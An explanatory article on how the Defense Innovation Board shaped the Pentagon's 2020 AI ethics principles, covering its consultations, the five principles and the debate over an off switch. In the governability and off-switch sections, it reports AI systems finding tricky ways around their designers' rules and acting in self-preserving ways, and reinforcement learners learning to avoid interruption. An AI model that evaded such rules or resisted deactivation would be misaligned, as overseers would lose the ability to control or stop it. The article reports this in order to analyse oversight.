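# How the Defense Innovation Board shaped and defended the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethical principles

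## Why did the Pentagon ask a board of technology executives for AI principles, and whom did the board consult?

The Defense Innovation Board is a committee of technology executives, scientists and academics that advises the US Secretary of Defense. On 31 October 2019 it recommended five ethical principles for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by the Department of Defense (DoD). The board summarized them by saying that DoD's use of AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. DoD adopted an edited version on 24 February 2020. The principles cover both weapons and non-combat work such as logistics, maintenance and personnel management.

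DoD asked the board for AI principles in July 2018, a few weeks after staff protests led Google not to renew a military AI contract. The board's chairman was a former chief executive of Google.

### The board and its powers

DoD set up the board in 2016 as a federal advisory committee, a body that US agencies may legally consult if it does much of its business in public. The Department of Defense (2018) renewed the board's charter in April 2018, allowing up to 20 members. Members needed some or all of three qualifications: sound judgement in running complex private-sector organisations, a record of adopting new technology, and a record of developing it. None of these concerned ethics, law or military service. Members were unpaid apart from travel costs and had to give advice free from conflict of interest. Critics later raised this condition because some members' companies stood to gain from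 military AI.

The board's chair was Eric Schmidt, who had run Google and then chaired its parent company, Alphabet. The board had 16 members when it voted on the principles, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles*. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) list 12 voting members present that day, five by telephone. Michael McQuade, vice president for research at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the principles. The others included Milo Medin, a vice president at Google; Richard Murray, an engineering professor at the California Institute of Technology; the computer designer Danny Hillis; Jen Pahlka, founder of the civic technology group Code for America; the roboticist Daniela Rus; the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson; and Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot.

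The Defense Innovation Board's advice is not binding. *AI Principles*, the short report that contains its recommendations, says that the board "does not speak for DoD" and that the department alone would decide what to do with the board's work.

### Project Maven and the July 2018 request

Project Maven was a DoD programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video, with Google as a contractor. Michael Klare reports in *Pentagon Seeks 'Ethical Principles' for AI Use* that more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition in the spring of 2018 asking the company to stop working on it. Google announced that it would let the contract lapse, and on 7 June it published its own AI principles, which ruled out building AI for weapons.

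Five weeks later, on 11 July 2018, the board held a quarterly public meeting in Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters. Brendan McCord, head of machine learning at a DoD unit that works with start-ups, told the members that DoD wanted their help in developing "AI principles for defense". C4ISRNET's *For DIUx, the future of AI is more than JAIC* (2018) reports that he made the request during a talk about the Joint AI Center, which DoD had created the month before to speed up its use of AI. The board had already urged DoD to adopt AI faster. Schmidt later said, in remarks that appear in CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*, that the board had played "a little bit of a role in suggesting and promoting" the centre.

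Josh Marcuse, the board's executive director, said in Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* that a published list would ease many of the concerns raised by "partners and potential partners." He also said that the demand came from inside the department, above all from its chief information officer, Dana Deasy, and had the full support of Jim Mattis, then Secretary of Defense.

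The opinions of software engineers mattered to the Pentagon because a revolt at one company threatened DoD's access to AI as well as its reputation. In the longer supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the members wrote that, for the first time in recent history, neither DoD nor its traditional suppliers controlled the leading edge of computing. Private companies held the data, the intellectual property and the skilled staff.

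The Pentagon probably had motives beyond reassurance. In the defence authorization act for 2019, Congress told DoD to put a senior official in charge of coordinating AI and developing ethical and legal policies on its use in operations. The board described its work as support for that mandate. Maven explains the timing of the request better than the need for it, which came from a gap in DoD's existing rules.

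### The rules already in force

The Law of War is the international law on conduct in armed conflict that the United States accepts. It consists of treaties, such as the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and customs that states follow out of a sense of legal duty. Its principle of military necessity permits whatever measures will defeat an enemy quickly, unless a rule prohibits them. Humanity forbids needless suffering, distinction requires forces to tell combatants from civilians, proportionality forbids excessive harm, and honour requires some fairness between opponents. These duties fall on people, so a commander who uses a weapon that picks its own targets must still judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The rules apply to new technology, including AI, but they give no guidance on a program that screens candidates for promotion. The Defense Innovation Board found that DoD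 had no formal ethics framework for non-combat uses in general.

DoD Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, governs autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The definition includes weapons that need no human input after activation, so Defense One was wrong to describe the requirement as a human veto over any action an autonomous system might take in combat.

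The directive did not amount to an AI policy because autonomy and AI only partly overlap. The board noted that Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner, two anti-radar drones that DoD cancelled in the 1980s, would count as autonomous weapons although they contained no AI. Sea Hunter, its example from the other side, is a submarine-hunting ship that can carry AI but does not need the directive's senior review because it is unarmed. The directive was DoD's best-known policy on autonomy, but it did not apply to Maven, the programme that had caused the protests, because Maven's software labelled video and did not fire weapons.

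### Fifteen months of consultation

Work began inside the Pentagon in August 2018, when DoD formed an informal working group on principles and ethics. Its roughly 25 organisations included the armed services and their lawyers, the Joint Staff, the Joint AI Center, the general counsel's office and several research contractors. Officials from partner countries also took part, and the group met 13 times. On 10 October the board formally approved the project and, as Inside Defense reported, planned nine months of public meetings and expert roundtables.

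The board planned to hold a closed roundtable and a public listening session at each of three universities, but it held only two of the public sessions. It held the closed roundtable at Harvard on 22 January 2019 but cancelled the public session it had announced for the next day. The federal government was partly shut down, the office that publishes official notices had closed, and an advisory committee may not hold a public meeting without such a notice. Inside Defense's *DIB kicks off public debate over AI principles for the U.S. military* (2019) called the public session at Carnegie Mellon on 14 March the first. The board also counted two sessions in total, but VentureBeat's *The U.S. military wants your opinion on AI ethics* counted three, at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and Carnegie Mellon University's *The Balance of AI, Ethics and the Military* (2019) called the university's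 event the second of three.

The Carnegie Mellon roundtable met the day before the public session there. At Stanford, the public session came first, on 25 April, and about two dozen people spoke for up to five minutes each. So many experts accepted invitations to the next day's roundtable that the board split it in two.

The board's appendix on the process names 38 people who attended the roundtables and 33 whom it interviewed, with one person on both lists. Several more asked the board to withhold their names. The guests included the retired general John Allen, Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Neil Davison of the Red Cross, and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They did not necessarily endorse the outcome. Altogether, the board reported receiving input from more than 100 experts inside and outside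 government and almost 200 pages of written comments.

The board used two exercises, held out of public view, to test the draft against realistic policy choices and current intelligence on how AI might be used in war. One was a classified "red team" session, in which participants attack a proposal to find its weaknesses, and the other was a table-top exercise, in which they talk through invented scenarios. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civil servants also "cross-examined" the draft. Heather Roff, an outside expert the board brought in for the project, wrote the supporting document with members of the science and technology subcommittee.

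The public had a last chance to speak on 31 October, after the board had voted unanimously in favour. Each speaker had two minutes.

### What participants asked for

Much of the testimony was about whether military AI would lead to more civilian deaths or fewer. Charles Allen, a DoD lawyer, opened the Stanford session by defending Project Maven, arguing that software that recognises objects in video could show commanders where the civilians are. Peter Dixon, a former marine who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan and whose company received DoD funding, asked whether more civilians die "from a lack of information or from information".

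The fullest version of this case came from MITRE, a non-profit research contractor that also sat in the internal working group. Niewood (2019), in *MITRE Statement to the Defense Innovation Board's Project on AI Principles*, described how the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By some reports, the ship's weapon system had recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew, under threat and with very little time, failed to take this in. Niewood imagined a missile with an AI seeker that recognises an airliner and shuts off the missile's fuze. This is a thought experiment, with no evidence that such a seeker would work, but it identifies a human failure that more human judgement at launch would not obviously have prevented.

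Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales who has campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, nevertheless granted in the Defense Innovation Board's *Public Comments* (2019) that smarter weapons could reduce harm. His example was a weapon that decides when to *prevent* an attack, which is very close to Niewood's missile. But he argued that none of these benefits requires a machine to choose whom to kill. He compared autonomous weapons to chemical weapons, which the United States does not use even though others do, and urged DoD to support similar limits for autonomous ones. At Stanford he added that AI is easy to copy, so the United States would not keep its lead and should expect these weapons to be used against it.

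The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, wanted weapons with AI to disarm themselves or return to base if they lost contact with their operators. It also wanted a rule that no AI system may ever decide to launch nuclear weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked for human control over the use of force, which it broke down into supervision, the ability to deactivate a weapon, predictability, and limits on the weapon's targets, area and time of operation.

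Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, said that people rely on computers too much and that a military system should sometimes report "I have no idea what I'm doing here, don't trust me". In his written submission, he explained that a machine-learning system is reliable only on inputs that resemble its training data, and that a user can easily take it beyond them without receiving any warning. Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, spoke of "a fairly large intellectual divide" between AI researchers and defence experts, neither of whom fully understood the other's motives. She thought that outside experts might have to work full time on preventing misuse and accidents, since some dangers may be visible only to people who work with the systems.

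Brian Michelson, writing from the private sector, took the opposite view and saw the greatest danger in an "overly risk averse approach" to research and testing. Monique Kuykendoll Quarterman, a consultant, objected that the board appeared to have no Black or Hispanic members. A research manager at Snap sent a short story in which a military AI enslaves humanity.

### Which requests reached the text

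It is hard to prove who influenced the principles, because many participants asked for similar things and the board rarely linked a passage to a particular comment. The board's appendix on the process credits only one group with changing the draft, the senior officers and officials who cross-examined it. The board wrote that their comments revealed operational problems that the principles might make worse, and helped it protect ethical use "without compromising mission effectiveness".

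For everyone else, we can compare what they requested with what the board published. This is easy for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, because it sent eleven numbered recommendations in its *Comments for DIB meeting* (2019). The right-hand column shows what corresponds to each in the board's five principles and the twelve practical recommendations that accompany them.

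| The institute's request | Counterpart in the board's text |
|---|---|
| Adopt the Asilomar AI Principles, which the institute developed in 2017 | None; the board surveyed existing sets and wrote its own |
| Keep separate rules for weapons and add guidance for other AI | Yes |
| Preserve human judgement and control over weapons, and press other states to do the same | In part: "appropriate levels of judgment", with no mention of control or of diplomacy |
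| Test critical systems by trying to provoke unethical advice | In part: stronger testing, without this test |
| Identify unacceptable uses | None; a classification of uses by risk instead |
| Share guidance and safety measures internationally | In part: an annual conference with outside voices |
| Train operators in machine ethics and AI safety | In part: AI training at all levels, with no mention of ethics |
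| Keep central inventories of AI systems, open to DoD's inspector general and to Congress | None |
| Update guidance regularly, with an independent body able to demand reviews | None; the Joint AI Center assesses implementation |
| Work with companies, academics and communities | Largely: closer ties with AI researchers |
| Study the psychological, social and political effects of military AI | In part: research on escalation and deterrence |

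A list of unacceptable uses, an inventory that Congress could inspect and a reviewer outside the chain of command were all missing, and each would have given someone a way to hold DoD to its commitments. The board took up technical and educational requests far more readily.

Lin's proposal was the clearest success. In the supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board wrote that AI systems "need to know when they do not know something" and should detect when they leave the domain of use, meaning the tasks and conditions for which their makers designed and tested them. A system that detected this might refer back to a human operator or halt. The board put this in its explanatory text as a matter for further research, and a footnote relaxes it for low-risk uses. The Arms Control Association got part of what it wanted. It had asked for shutdown when contact is lost, and the fifth principle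 provides for human or automated shutdown when a system behaves in unintended ways. Neither the principles nor the recommendations contain anything like the association's proposed rule on nuclear weapons.

The board also included the argument that AI saves lives, but it did not need MITRE or Dixon to supply it. Its appendix on the Law of War quotes an American diplomatic paper from August 2018, which predates both of their contributions. According to that paper, using a new technology that helps protect civilians is likely to be more ethical than refraining.

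The board did not recommend a ban on autonomous weapons. In a footnote, it acknowledged that some commenters wanted one and referred them to the same appendix, where it restated DoD's position that existing law already governs weapons with AI because its duties bind the people who use them. That fairly answers anyone who thinks such weapons escape the law, but it doesn't address Walsh's strategic warning about how easily rivals could copy the weapons.

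## What do the five principles require, and how did concern for warfighting shape their wording?

The Defense Innovation Board cut 25 draft principles to five, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*. Each sets a goal for DoD in one sentence. Most of the practical detail is in the supporting document, where the board explained how DoD might meet each goal. It added that some principles may override others depending on the context, but it gave no order of priority.

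To see what the principles require, suppose a contractor builds software that scans surveillance drone video and flags vehicles it classifies as enemy rocket launchers. An operator checks the flags, and a commander decides whether to strike. The contractor trained the software on daytime footage of a desert.

### Responsible

Under the first principle, people should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and remain responsible for how DoD develops, deploys and uses AI, and for the results. *Ethical AI For War?* (Breaking Defense, 2019) quotes McQuade telling reporters, "You definitely can't say 'the machine screwed up, oh well.'" The board reasoned that AI systems are tools with no legal or moral agency, so they cannot be blamed.

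The board described three layers of responsibility. Before hostilities, responsibility lies with the people who have authority over a system's requirements, design, purchase, testing and training. For the drone software, these would include the programme manager and the testers who approved it. Their authority often overlaps. The board warned that people tend to trace responsibility only after a failure, when it is too late.

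During hostilities, commanders and operators bear responsibility under the Law of War, their rules of engagement and the chain of command. The board compared a commander's decision to use an AI system to voluntary, intentional and informed consent. Being informed is the most demanding of these conditions. A commander who orders a strike on a vehicle the software has flagged needs to know how often the software mistakes a lorry for a launcher, so DoD must supply training and information before it can reasonably hold that commander to account.

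After hostilities, DoD can discipline or prosecute its own people, and the United States itself is responsible for wrongful acts by its forces. The board saw a possible weakness in the rules for suppliers. The government indemnifies some of them against liability for harm to third parties, which may encourage them to take more risks. The board thought this worth considering but proposed no change.

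The word "appropriate" comes from Directive 3000.09, DoD's policy on autonomous weapons. The board defended it by citing a 2016 American diplomatic statement, which argued that no single standard could suit every weapon because the right level of judgement depends on what the weapon does, how the operator interacts with it, how close civilians are, and other factors. That is a good reason not to fix one level for all weapons, but it does not explain why the principle sets no minimum. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, told Fortune (2020) that the word was "open to a lot of interpretations". Breaking Defense noted that the principle could conceivably allow a weapon that decides by itself to kill, provided the people who designed and commanded it answered for the result.

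Judgement also takes time, because leaders must devise an "off-ramp", a political or diplomatic way out of a confrontation, and communicate it to the other side. Two opposing AI systems might escalate before leaders could do this. The board modelled its remedy on the stock-market circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices reach a set threshold. Military versions might cap the type or amount of force a system may use, separate AI cyber systems from one another, or require several layers of authorisation. For example, if a commander let the drone software trigger strikes by itself, a cap might stop it after three strikes until a senior officer approved more.

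The board asked DoD only to consider such measures. In a footnote, it mentioned that two scholars associated with the Air Force had recently proposed an AI-based nuclear command system similar to Russia's "dead hand". The board reported that the head of the Joint AI Center and a former deputy secretary of defense personally opposed deploying any such system, but the board did not state its own view.

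### Why "equitable" and not "fair"

Under the second principle, DoD should take "deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias" that would inadvertently harm people, in combat or elsewhere. AI researchers usually call this subject fairness. The Defense Innovation Board used that word in its explanation but kept it out of the principle, because DoD has a saying that fights should not be fair. The department wants an unfair advantage over its adversaries, partly to deter them from starting a war. VentureBeat reported that when McQuade presented the principles at Georgetown University on 31 October, he cautioned that "in many cases the Department of Defense should not be fair". He said the firm principle was to have no unintended bias.

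This argument confuses two meanings of "fair". A military advantage is unfair to the opponent, whereas fairness in machine learning is largely about whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others without good reason. An army could overwhelm its enemy while using software that is equally accurate about all civilians. The board could therefore have defined "fair" in the second sense without costing DoD any advantage. The qualifiers "unintended" and "inadvertently" do more to protect military freedom than the word "equitable" does.

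The principles allow for bias that designers introduce deliberately. The board wanted AI systems to be "appropriately biased to target certain adversarial combatants more successfully" and to minimise harm to civilians. In the drone software, a deliberate bias might give extra weight to the shape of a launch rail. If most of the launchers in the training footage sat on a model of lorry that local farmers also drive, the software might develop an unintended bias and could flag the farmers.

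Finding more enemies and sparing civilians can conflict. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass under the drone and ten of them are launchers. If the software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it produces about 50 false alarms. Its makers could set it to flag more readily and catch the tenth launcher, but it would normally raise more false alarms too. The principle sets no limit on this trade-off, so it leaves the decision to commanders and the Law of War.

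The board expected the principle to matter more outside combat, since DoD already intends to harm its adversaries. Its main examples were civilian. In 2016 a judge ruled that Idaho's automated formula for allocating disability benefits violated due process. The formula used flawed data and contained statistical errors, and the state had not disclosed it to recipients. The board conceded that the formula might not have been AI. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruitment tool that favoured men. The tool apparently did so because it had learned from ten years of applications that came mostly from men.

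DoD could make the same mistake with old promotion records. The board therefore recommended checks on data, privacy protection, expiry dates for personal data and a way for staff to dispute machine evaluations of them. It offered nothing as concrete for civilians whom a targeting system might misidentify, although they have the most to lose from unintended bias. Breaking Defense pointed out that similar errors in combat could lead a system to classify innocent people as legitimate targets.

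### Traceable

Under the third principle, DoD's AI engineering should be advanced enough for technical experts to have "an appropriate understanding" of its systems, and others should be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation. The Defense Innovation Board chose the word "traceable" to match the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which the United States had approved in May 2019.

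The principle requires less than Breaking Defense suggested when it took it to mean that AI cannot be a "black box" whose decisions people are unable to understand. Experts could know exactly how engineers built and trained the drone software and still be unable to explain why it flagged a particular lorry. The board discussed explanations of individual outputs under reliability, where it made the level of explanation depend on the mission.

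The board's main tool during development was the datasheet, a document that accompanies a dataset. Timnit Gebru and other AI researchers had proposed it, and Microsoft, Google and IBM were trying out similar schemes. A datasheet records how and when the data were collected, what population they represent, how they were cleaned and labelled, and which uses they suit. The datasheet for the drone software would show that all the footage came from a desert in daylight, a warning to any commander who planned to use the software over a snow-covered city.

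Once a system is in use, staff could periodically test it with hypothetical cases, looking for bias or sudden failures on unfamiliar inputs. The board suggested this for systems that keep learning in the field, because nobody can trace all the data they take in. Staff could also review a system's performance after each deployment, though small devices near the front may not have enough storage for the records.

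Access logs would show who used a system and for what purpose. If another unit borrowed the launcher software to look for smugglers' vans, the log would show this untested use and who chose it. This supports the first principle, but only inside the department. The board wanted developers to give their documents to the appropriate people in DoD, and the principle does not require anyone to show them to Congress, the courts or the public.

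### Reliable

Under the fourth principle, every AI system should have an explicit domain of use, and DoD should test and assure its safety, security and robustness within that domain throughout the system's life. For the drone software, the domain might be daytime video of open desert shot from a certain range of altitudes.

DoD has long tested weapons, but the Defense Innovation Board judged the traditional methods insufficient for some machine-learning systems. A system that learns in the field can change after testers have approved it, so some of the checking has to happen while it runs. Even "frozen" systems, which stop learning before deployment, need new methods, and retraining one on new data creates a new model. If the contractor added footage of a new enemy launcher every month, testers would need to check each time that the software recognised it and had not become worse at recognising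 the old ones.

Combinations of systems are harder to test. The drone software might send its flags to a program that ranks targets, which might send its list to another that assigns weapons. Each could pass its own tests and still cause a failure when used with the others. The board wrote that testing such combinations adequately "may in fact be impossible", because there are too many possible situations to test or simulate. It recommended more simulation, better test designs and written records of every assumption. Those measures would reduce the risk but might still leave DoD unable to give the assurance that the principle requires. The board acknowledged that no organisation could claim to have solved all the challenges in the principles.

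The explanation is also more lenient than the principle. The board wrote that a system might need less assurance, or even none, if it put nobody's life, well-being or property at risk. This exception is sensible for a program that schedules meeting rooms, and the drone software would still have to meet the stricter standard.

### Governable

Under the fifth principle, systems should do what their designers intended and be able to detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption. People or an automated mechanism should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that starts to behave in unintended ways. According to a footnote, "harm" may include damage to DoD's own infrastructure, communications or ability to conduct operations, so avoiding harm in this sense directly serves military effectiveness.

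The Defense Innovation Board advised designers to first list the ways a system could fail, such as through enemy manipulation or a factor they had overlooked. Designers should then, where appropriate, build the system so that a fault stays in one part and an operator can safely interrupt the system.

Safe interruption is a particular problem in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. If an interruption reduces its reward, the software may learn to avoid interruptions. The board cited 2016 work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that such software can learn to behave optimally even when operators interrupt it. The drone software only labels video and learns nothing from being stopped, so an operator could simply turn it off. It might also automatically stop flagging vehicles when it detected snow.

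In the strictest sentence of its explanation, the board wrote that DoD should not use systems whose full deployment may lead to unintended harmful outcomes, but the principle itself does not include this prohibition.

### The off-switch debate

The board changed the fifth principle at the meeting where it approved all five. Klare (2019) wrote in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* that this principle particularly concerned arms-control advocates because it affects whether commanders can prevent unintended escalation, especially in a nuclear crisis.

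According to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes, the discussion "swirled around" the off switch and mainly involved Hillis, Murray, McQuade, Medin, Rus, Pahlka and Schmidt. Hillis was on the telephone, and technical difficulties made the exchange harder. The minutes list a transcript as an attachment, but the transcript page is blank. The official video, DVIDS's *Defense Innovation Board Holds Quarterly Public Meeting* (2019), has no captions, so the best record in writing comes from reporters.

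FedScoop's *Defense Innovation Board debuts AI ethics principles for defense* and Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) both printed the draft. The draft called for AI systems with the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended escalatory or other behavior". It did not mention a person, and the most natural reading is that the machines themselves would switch the systems off.

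Hillis objected that AI systems he had tried to govern found "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them", CSET reported. He said some of their behaviour was "kind of self-preserving" and departed from the designer's goals. If he was right, it would be unwise to let such a system control its own off switch. Hillis wanted the text to state explicitly that a human could reliably deactivate any DoD AI system (Defense Daily, 2019).

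The competing concern was speed. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* says that the debate seemed to be about whether systems would have to be slow enough for humans to intervene, which would often defeat their purpose. A system that shoots down incoming missiles, for instance, may have only seconds to act.

VentureBeat reported an amendment, probably an interim version, that provided only for "human disengagement". Schmidt then proposed allowing either a human or an automatic system to do the deactivation, according to Defense Daily. The final text provides for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation", and the board approved it in a unanimous voice vote.

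Hillis got the word "human" into the principle, but because of the "or", a system with an automatic cut-out and no human control over it would still comply. C4ISRNET reported that the change emphasised the importance of humans being able to deactivate a system, but the members' comments do not support that reading. McQuade told reporters that whether a machine or a person stopped unintended behaviour was "probably not as relevant" as the ability to stop it. Medin said that the draft had already allowed for a human, and that Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there".

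Schmidt told reporters there was a line DoD should not cross because doing so would violate the idea of "a human in the loop", Federal News Network reported. But the supporting document he had just voted for says humans cannot be in the loop all the time.

### Footnote 85 and the supervising processor

In footnote 85 of the supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board gave its military reason for the principle's wording. It said it was worth discussing whether DoD should design AI systems that it can disable completely. But it noted that DoD might already use systems without AI that it cannot turn off or call back after a certain point, and that "setting a higher bar for AI systems could constrain the Department". The board added that it was not unreasonable to worry about AI systems learning to disobey commands, and that these considerations explained how it had framed the principle.

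The comparison with existing weapons is fair for a missile in its last seconds of flight, with or without AI, but much weaker for a weapon that searches an area for hours. Hillis was worried about unpredictable behaviour, and although an artillery shell cannot be recalled, it cannot choose a new target. The board could have required a human off switch wherever there is time to use one, which would have addressed most of his concern without restricting fast defensive systems.

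Medin told reporters how an automatic off switch might work without relying on the AI to monitor itself. Engineers would add separate hardware or "a dedicated processor" to prevent the software from ever taking certain actions. Breaking Defense reports that this added component could run conventional software with predictable if-then rules. In some cases it could be a hardware cut-out that physically prevents an action, which the article compares to the gear that stopped early fighter planes from shooting their own propellers.

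If the drone software could order strikes, a supervising processor might compare each strike's coordinates with a map and block any outside the agreed area. This is a good answer to Hillis as long as the AI cannot alter the processor. But it works only for rules that engineers can write in advance and simple equipment can check, such as a rule against firing outside an area. The processor could not enforce a rule against mistaking a farmer's lorry for a launcher, because it would need to recognise launchers better than the AI does.

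Medin considered cyber operations the harder case. Federal News Network reported him saying that DoD cannot limit the scope of a cyber operation as it can in the physical world, and that the effects on linked systems may be hard to understand. Without such limits, a supervising processor would have no obvious boundary to enforce. The board also thought that digital systems in particular might escalate too quickly for people to find a way to de-escalate.

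## Why did the board say the principles would not hamper warfighting, and do its arguments hold?

The Defense Innovation Board ended its report by saying that it had designed the principles to enable AI systems that help DoD deter war and protect the country, not to "restrict the Department's capabilities". In the supporting document, the board called it "historically and practically false" to view ethics as a late-stage constraint on innovation, and thus on military effectiveness.

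The board's drafting suggests that it was less sure than it sounded that ethical principles would not hamper warfighting. It revised the draft after senior officers' warnings and decided against requiring a human off switch because it feared constraining DoD.

### Existing law and the gaps in it

The board's simplest argument was that the principles "arise from existing and widely accepted ethical and legal commitments". A principle that repeats the Law of War puts no new limits on a commander who already has to obey it.

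Even the off switch has some basis in existing rules. An appendix to the Defense Innovation Board's supporting document quotes DoD's Law of War Manual on precautions that a person using an autonomous weapon may have to take to protect civilians, such as monitoring the weapon or building in a mechanism that deactivates it after a certain time.

However, the members also said they were adding to the existing framework. The Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019) says they meant the principles to address only new questions that the framework may not cover. McQuade told the October meeting that AI was fundamentally different from "just another piece of technology" because it could augment or replace human judgement, Defense Daily reported. The third principle calls for contractors to document their training data, which the Law of War does not,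 and this paperwork takes time.

It is also unclear whether people can comply with the law when they use AI. At the Stanford session, Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked whether commanders would be able to understand how an algorithm reaches its conclusions (C4ISRNET, 2019). Suchman pointed out that a weapon can precisely hit someone whom an AI system has wrongly identified as a combatant. Harvard's Belfer Center considers the legal guardrails for autonomous weapons and AI decision aids unfinished, and warns of a "regulatory vacuum" that makes violations of the laws of war more likely. The principles could help fill that gap only if they demand more than DoD's existing rules do.

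### More caution for riskier uses

The board wanted the checks on an AI system to depend on its risk. In its ninth recommendation, it asked the Joint AI Center to classify DoD's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk. It said DoD should then encourage the rapid adoption of mature technology in low-risk uses, and apply more scrutiny where the technology is immature or a failure could do serious harm.

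This is a sensible way to spend a limited testing budget. If a program that forecasts demand for printer paper can skip most of the checks, testers have more time for software that flags rocket launchers in drone video. DoD also runs far more offices, warehouses and repair shops than a typical company, so adopting AI faster there could be worth a lot.

But this argument is a weak answer to worries about warfighting, because most combat uses carry a high risk and so would get the extra scrutiny and delay. The risk may also be hard to classify, because it depends on how people use a system. Even maintenance software can be dangerous if it misses a crack in a helicopter's rotor, and software that only labels video can lead to a strike.

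### The twelve recommendations

The classification was one of twelve practical recommendations that the Defense Innovation Board attached to the principles. The board assigned each recommendation to an office or group of offices.

| Recommendation | Who should act |
|---|---|
| 1. Issue the principles formally, so that they last | Joint AI Center, advising the Secretary of Defense |
| 2. Set up a senior committee to oversee AI strategy and keep projects consistent with the principles | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
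| 3. Develop AI engineering as a discipline | Research and engineering office, service laboratories |
| 4. Train staff in AI, from junior ranks to senior leaders | Every service, command and agency |
| 5. Study how AI affects competition, deterrence and escalation | Policy office, Office of Net Assessment |
| 6. Fund research on making AI results reproducible | Research and engineering office |
| 7. Explore benchmarks for reliability, including comparisons with people | Research and engineering office |
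| 8. Strengthen testing and evaluation | Office of Developmental Test and Evaluation |
| 9. Classify uses of AI by risk | Joint AI Center |
| 10. Assess whether DoD is implementing the principles properly | Joint AI Center |
| 11. Start a university research programme on AI safety, security and robustness | Research and engineering office, services' research offices |
| 12. Hold an annual conference on the same subjects, with outside voices | Joint AI Center |

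Many of these measures would make DoD better at using AI even if nobody there cared about ethics, because trained staff, reproducible results and good tests are useful to any military. This overlap is probably the best support for the board's claim that ethics and effectiveness go together.

The recommendations are weaker as a means of enforcement. They contain no deadlines or budgets, and they don't expressly give anyone the power to stop a project. DoD had created the Joint AI Center to speed up the use of AI, and the board also wanted it to judge the risks and check compliance. An office with both jobs has a reason to be lenient when a careful review would delay a system it wants in use.

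Charles Mathewes, a scholar of religious ethics, complained in *Kantian terminators* that the board had not tried to include an independent ethical assessment. He compared the result to Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil". He was right that the assessment was missing, but he went too far when he said he saw no sign of support for further ethical reflection, because the annual conference was to examine the ethics of AI safety.

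### Tested systems and the naval reactors

The Defense Innovation Board expected trust to make AI more useful in combat. Commanders may ignore a system they do not understand, even when it is right. The board noted that AI decision aids can recommend plans that are effective but look unorthodox to people. It considered being able to understand an aid's reasoning critical to developing trust, at least in the near term.

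The board's main example of careful engineering was the US Navy's nuclear-powered ships. According to a fact sheet by the Navy and the government's nuclear security agency, the ships had travelled more than 162 million miles over more than five decades and accumulated over 6,900 reactor-years of operation, without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that damaged human health or marine life. The board used this record to show that DoD could build a culture of safety around a dangerous and complicated technology. It added that it was not proposing to use AI in DoD's nuclear enterprise.

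The submarine reactor example shows that strict engineering standards and military power can coexist. A captain who had to worry about the reactor would be less effective. But the example is a poor guide to how easily DoD could repeat the success with AI. A reactor does one job under well-understood physics. An enemy could repaint a lorry to confuse an AI system that identifies vehicles, but has no similar way to confuse a reactor. A reactor's safety record also builds up over years of running similar machines, while software that DoD retrains every month changes too often to build up a comparable record.

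*Ethics for an automated army* describes a later case that is closer to the board's subject. A team used DoD's guidelines for AI contractors to review a system that examines x-ray images. The team realised that the system could deny critical care to patients with certain rare conditions, so it tested the system on rare classes of image. The review took some work and made the tool safer. This is a single case and did not involve combat, but it shows how an ethical check can find an ordinary defect.

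Trusting an AI system helps only if the system works well, and more testing should lead commanders to use a poor system less. DoD would first need good tests, and the board's seventh recommendation asked it only to "explore" how to design benchmarks.

### Engineers, the public and "ethics-washing"

The Pentagon needed private companies' help with AI, and the board thought openness about its values would make that help easier to get. McQuade said DoD had to be clear with both the people who would use the systems and the public. After Google decided to leave Project Maven, Marcuse, the executive director, had told a technology conference that engineers who objected to DoD's approach "should be active participants" in keeping ethics and safety at the forefront, MeriTalk reported.

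The National Interest's *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* said the principles might relieve some tech employees' concerns. That is plausible for engineers who fear that DoD will use AI carelessly, but those who refuse to help select targets at all have little reason to change their position, since the principles permit that use. The Defense Innovation Board also gave other reasons why DoD had grown more distant from companies and universities over thirty years. It called for changes to purchasing, research funding and the treatment of small start-ups, which a statement of ethics could not bring about.

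After DoD adopted its version in February 2020, Suchman, who had attended one of the board's roundtables, said she worried the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. Ethics-washing means using ethical language to improve an organisation's image without changing what it does. The Next Web (2020) objected that DoD promised deliberate steps against unintended bias but did not explain how it would take them. This criticism applies more to the one-sentence principles than to the board's work as a whole, because the board's supporting document does suggest some steps, mostly for personnel systems.

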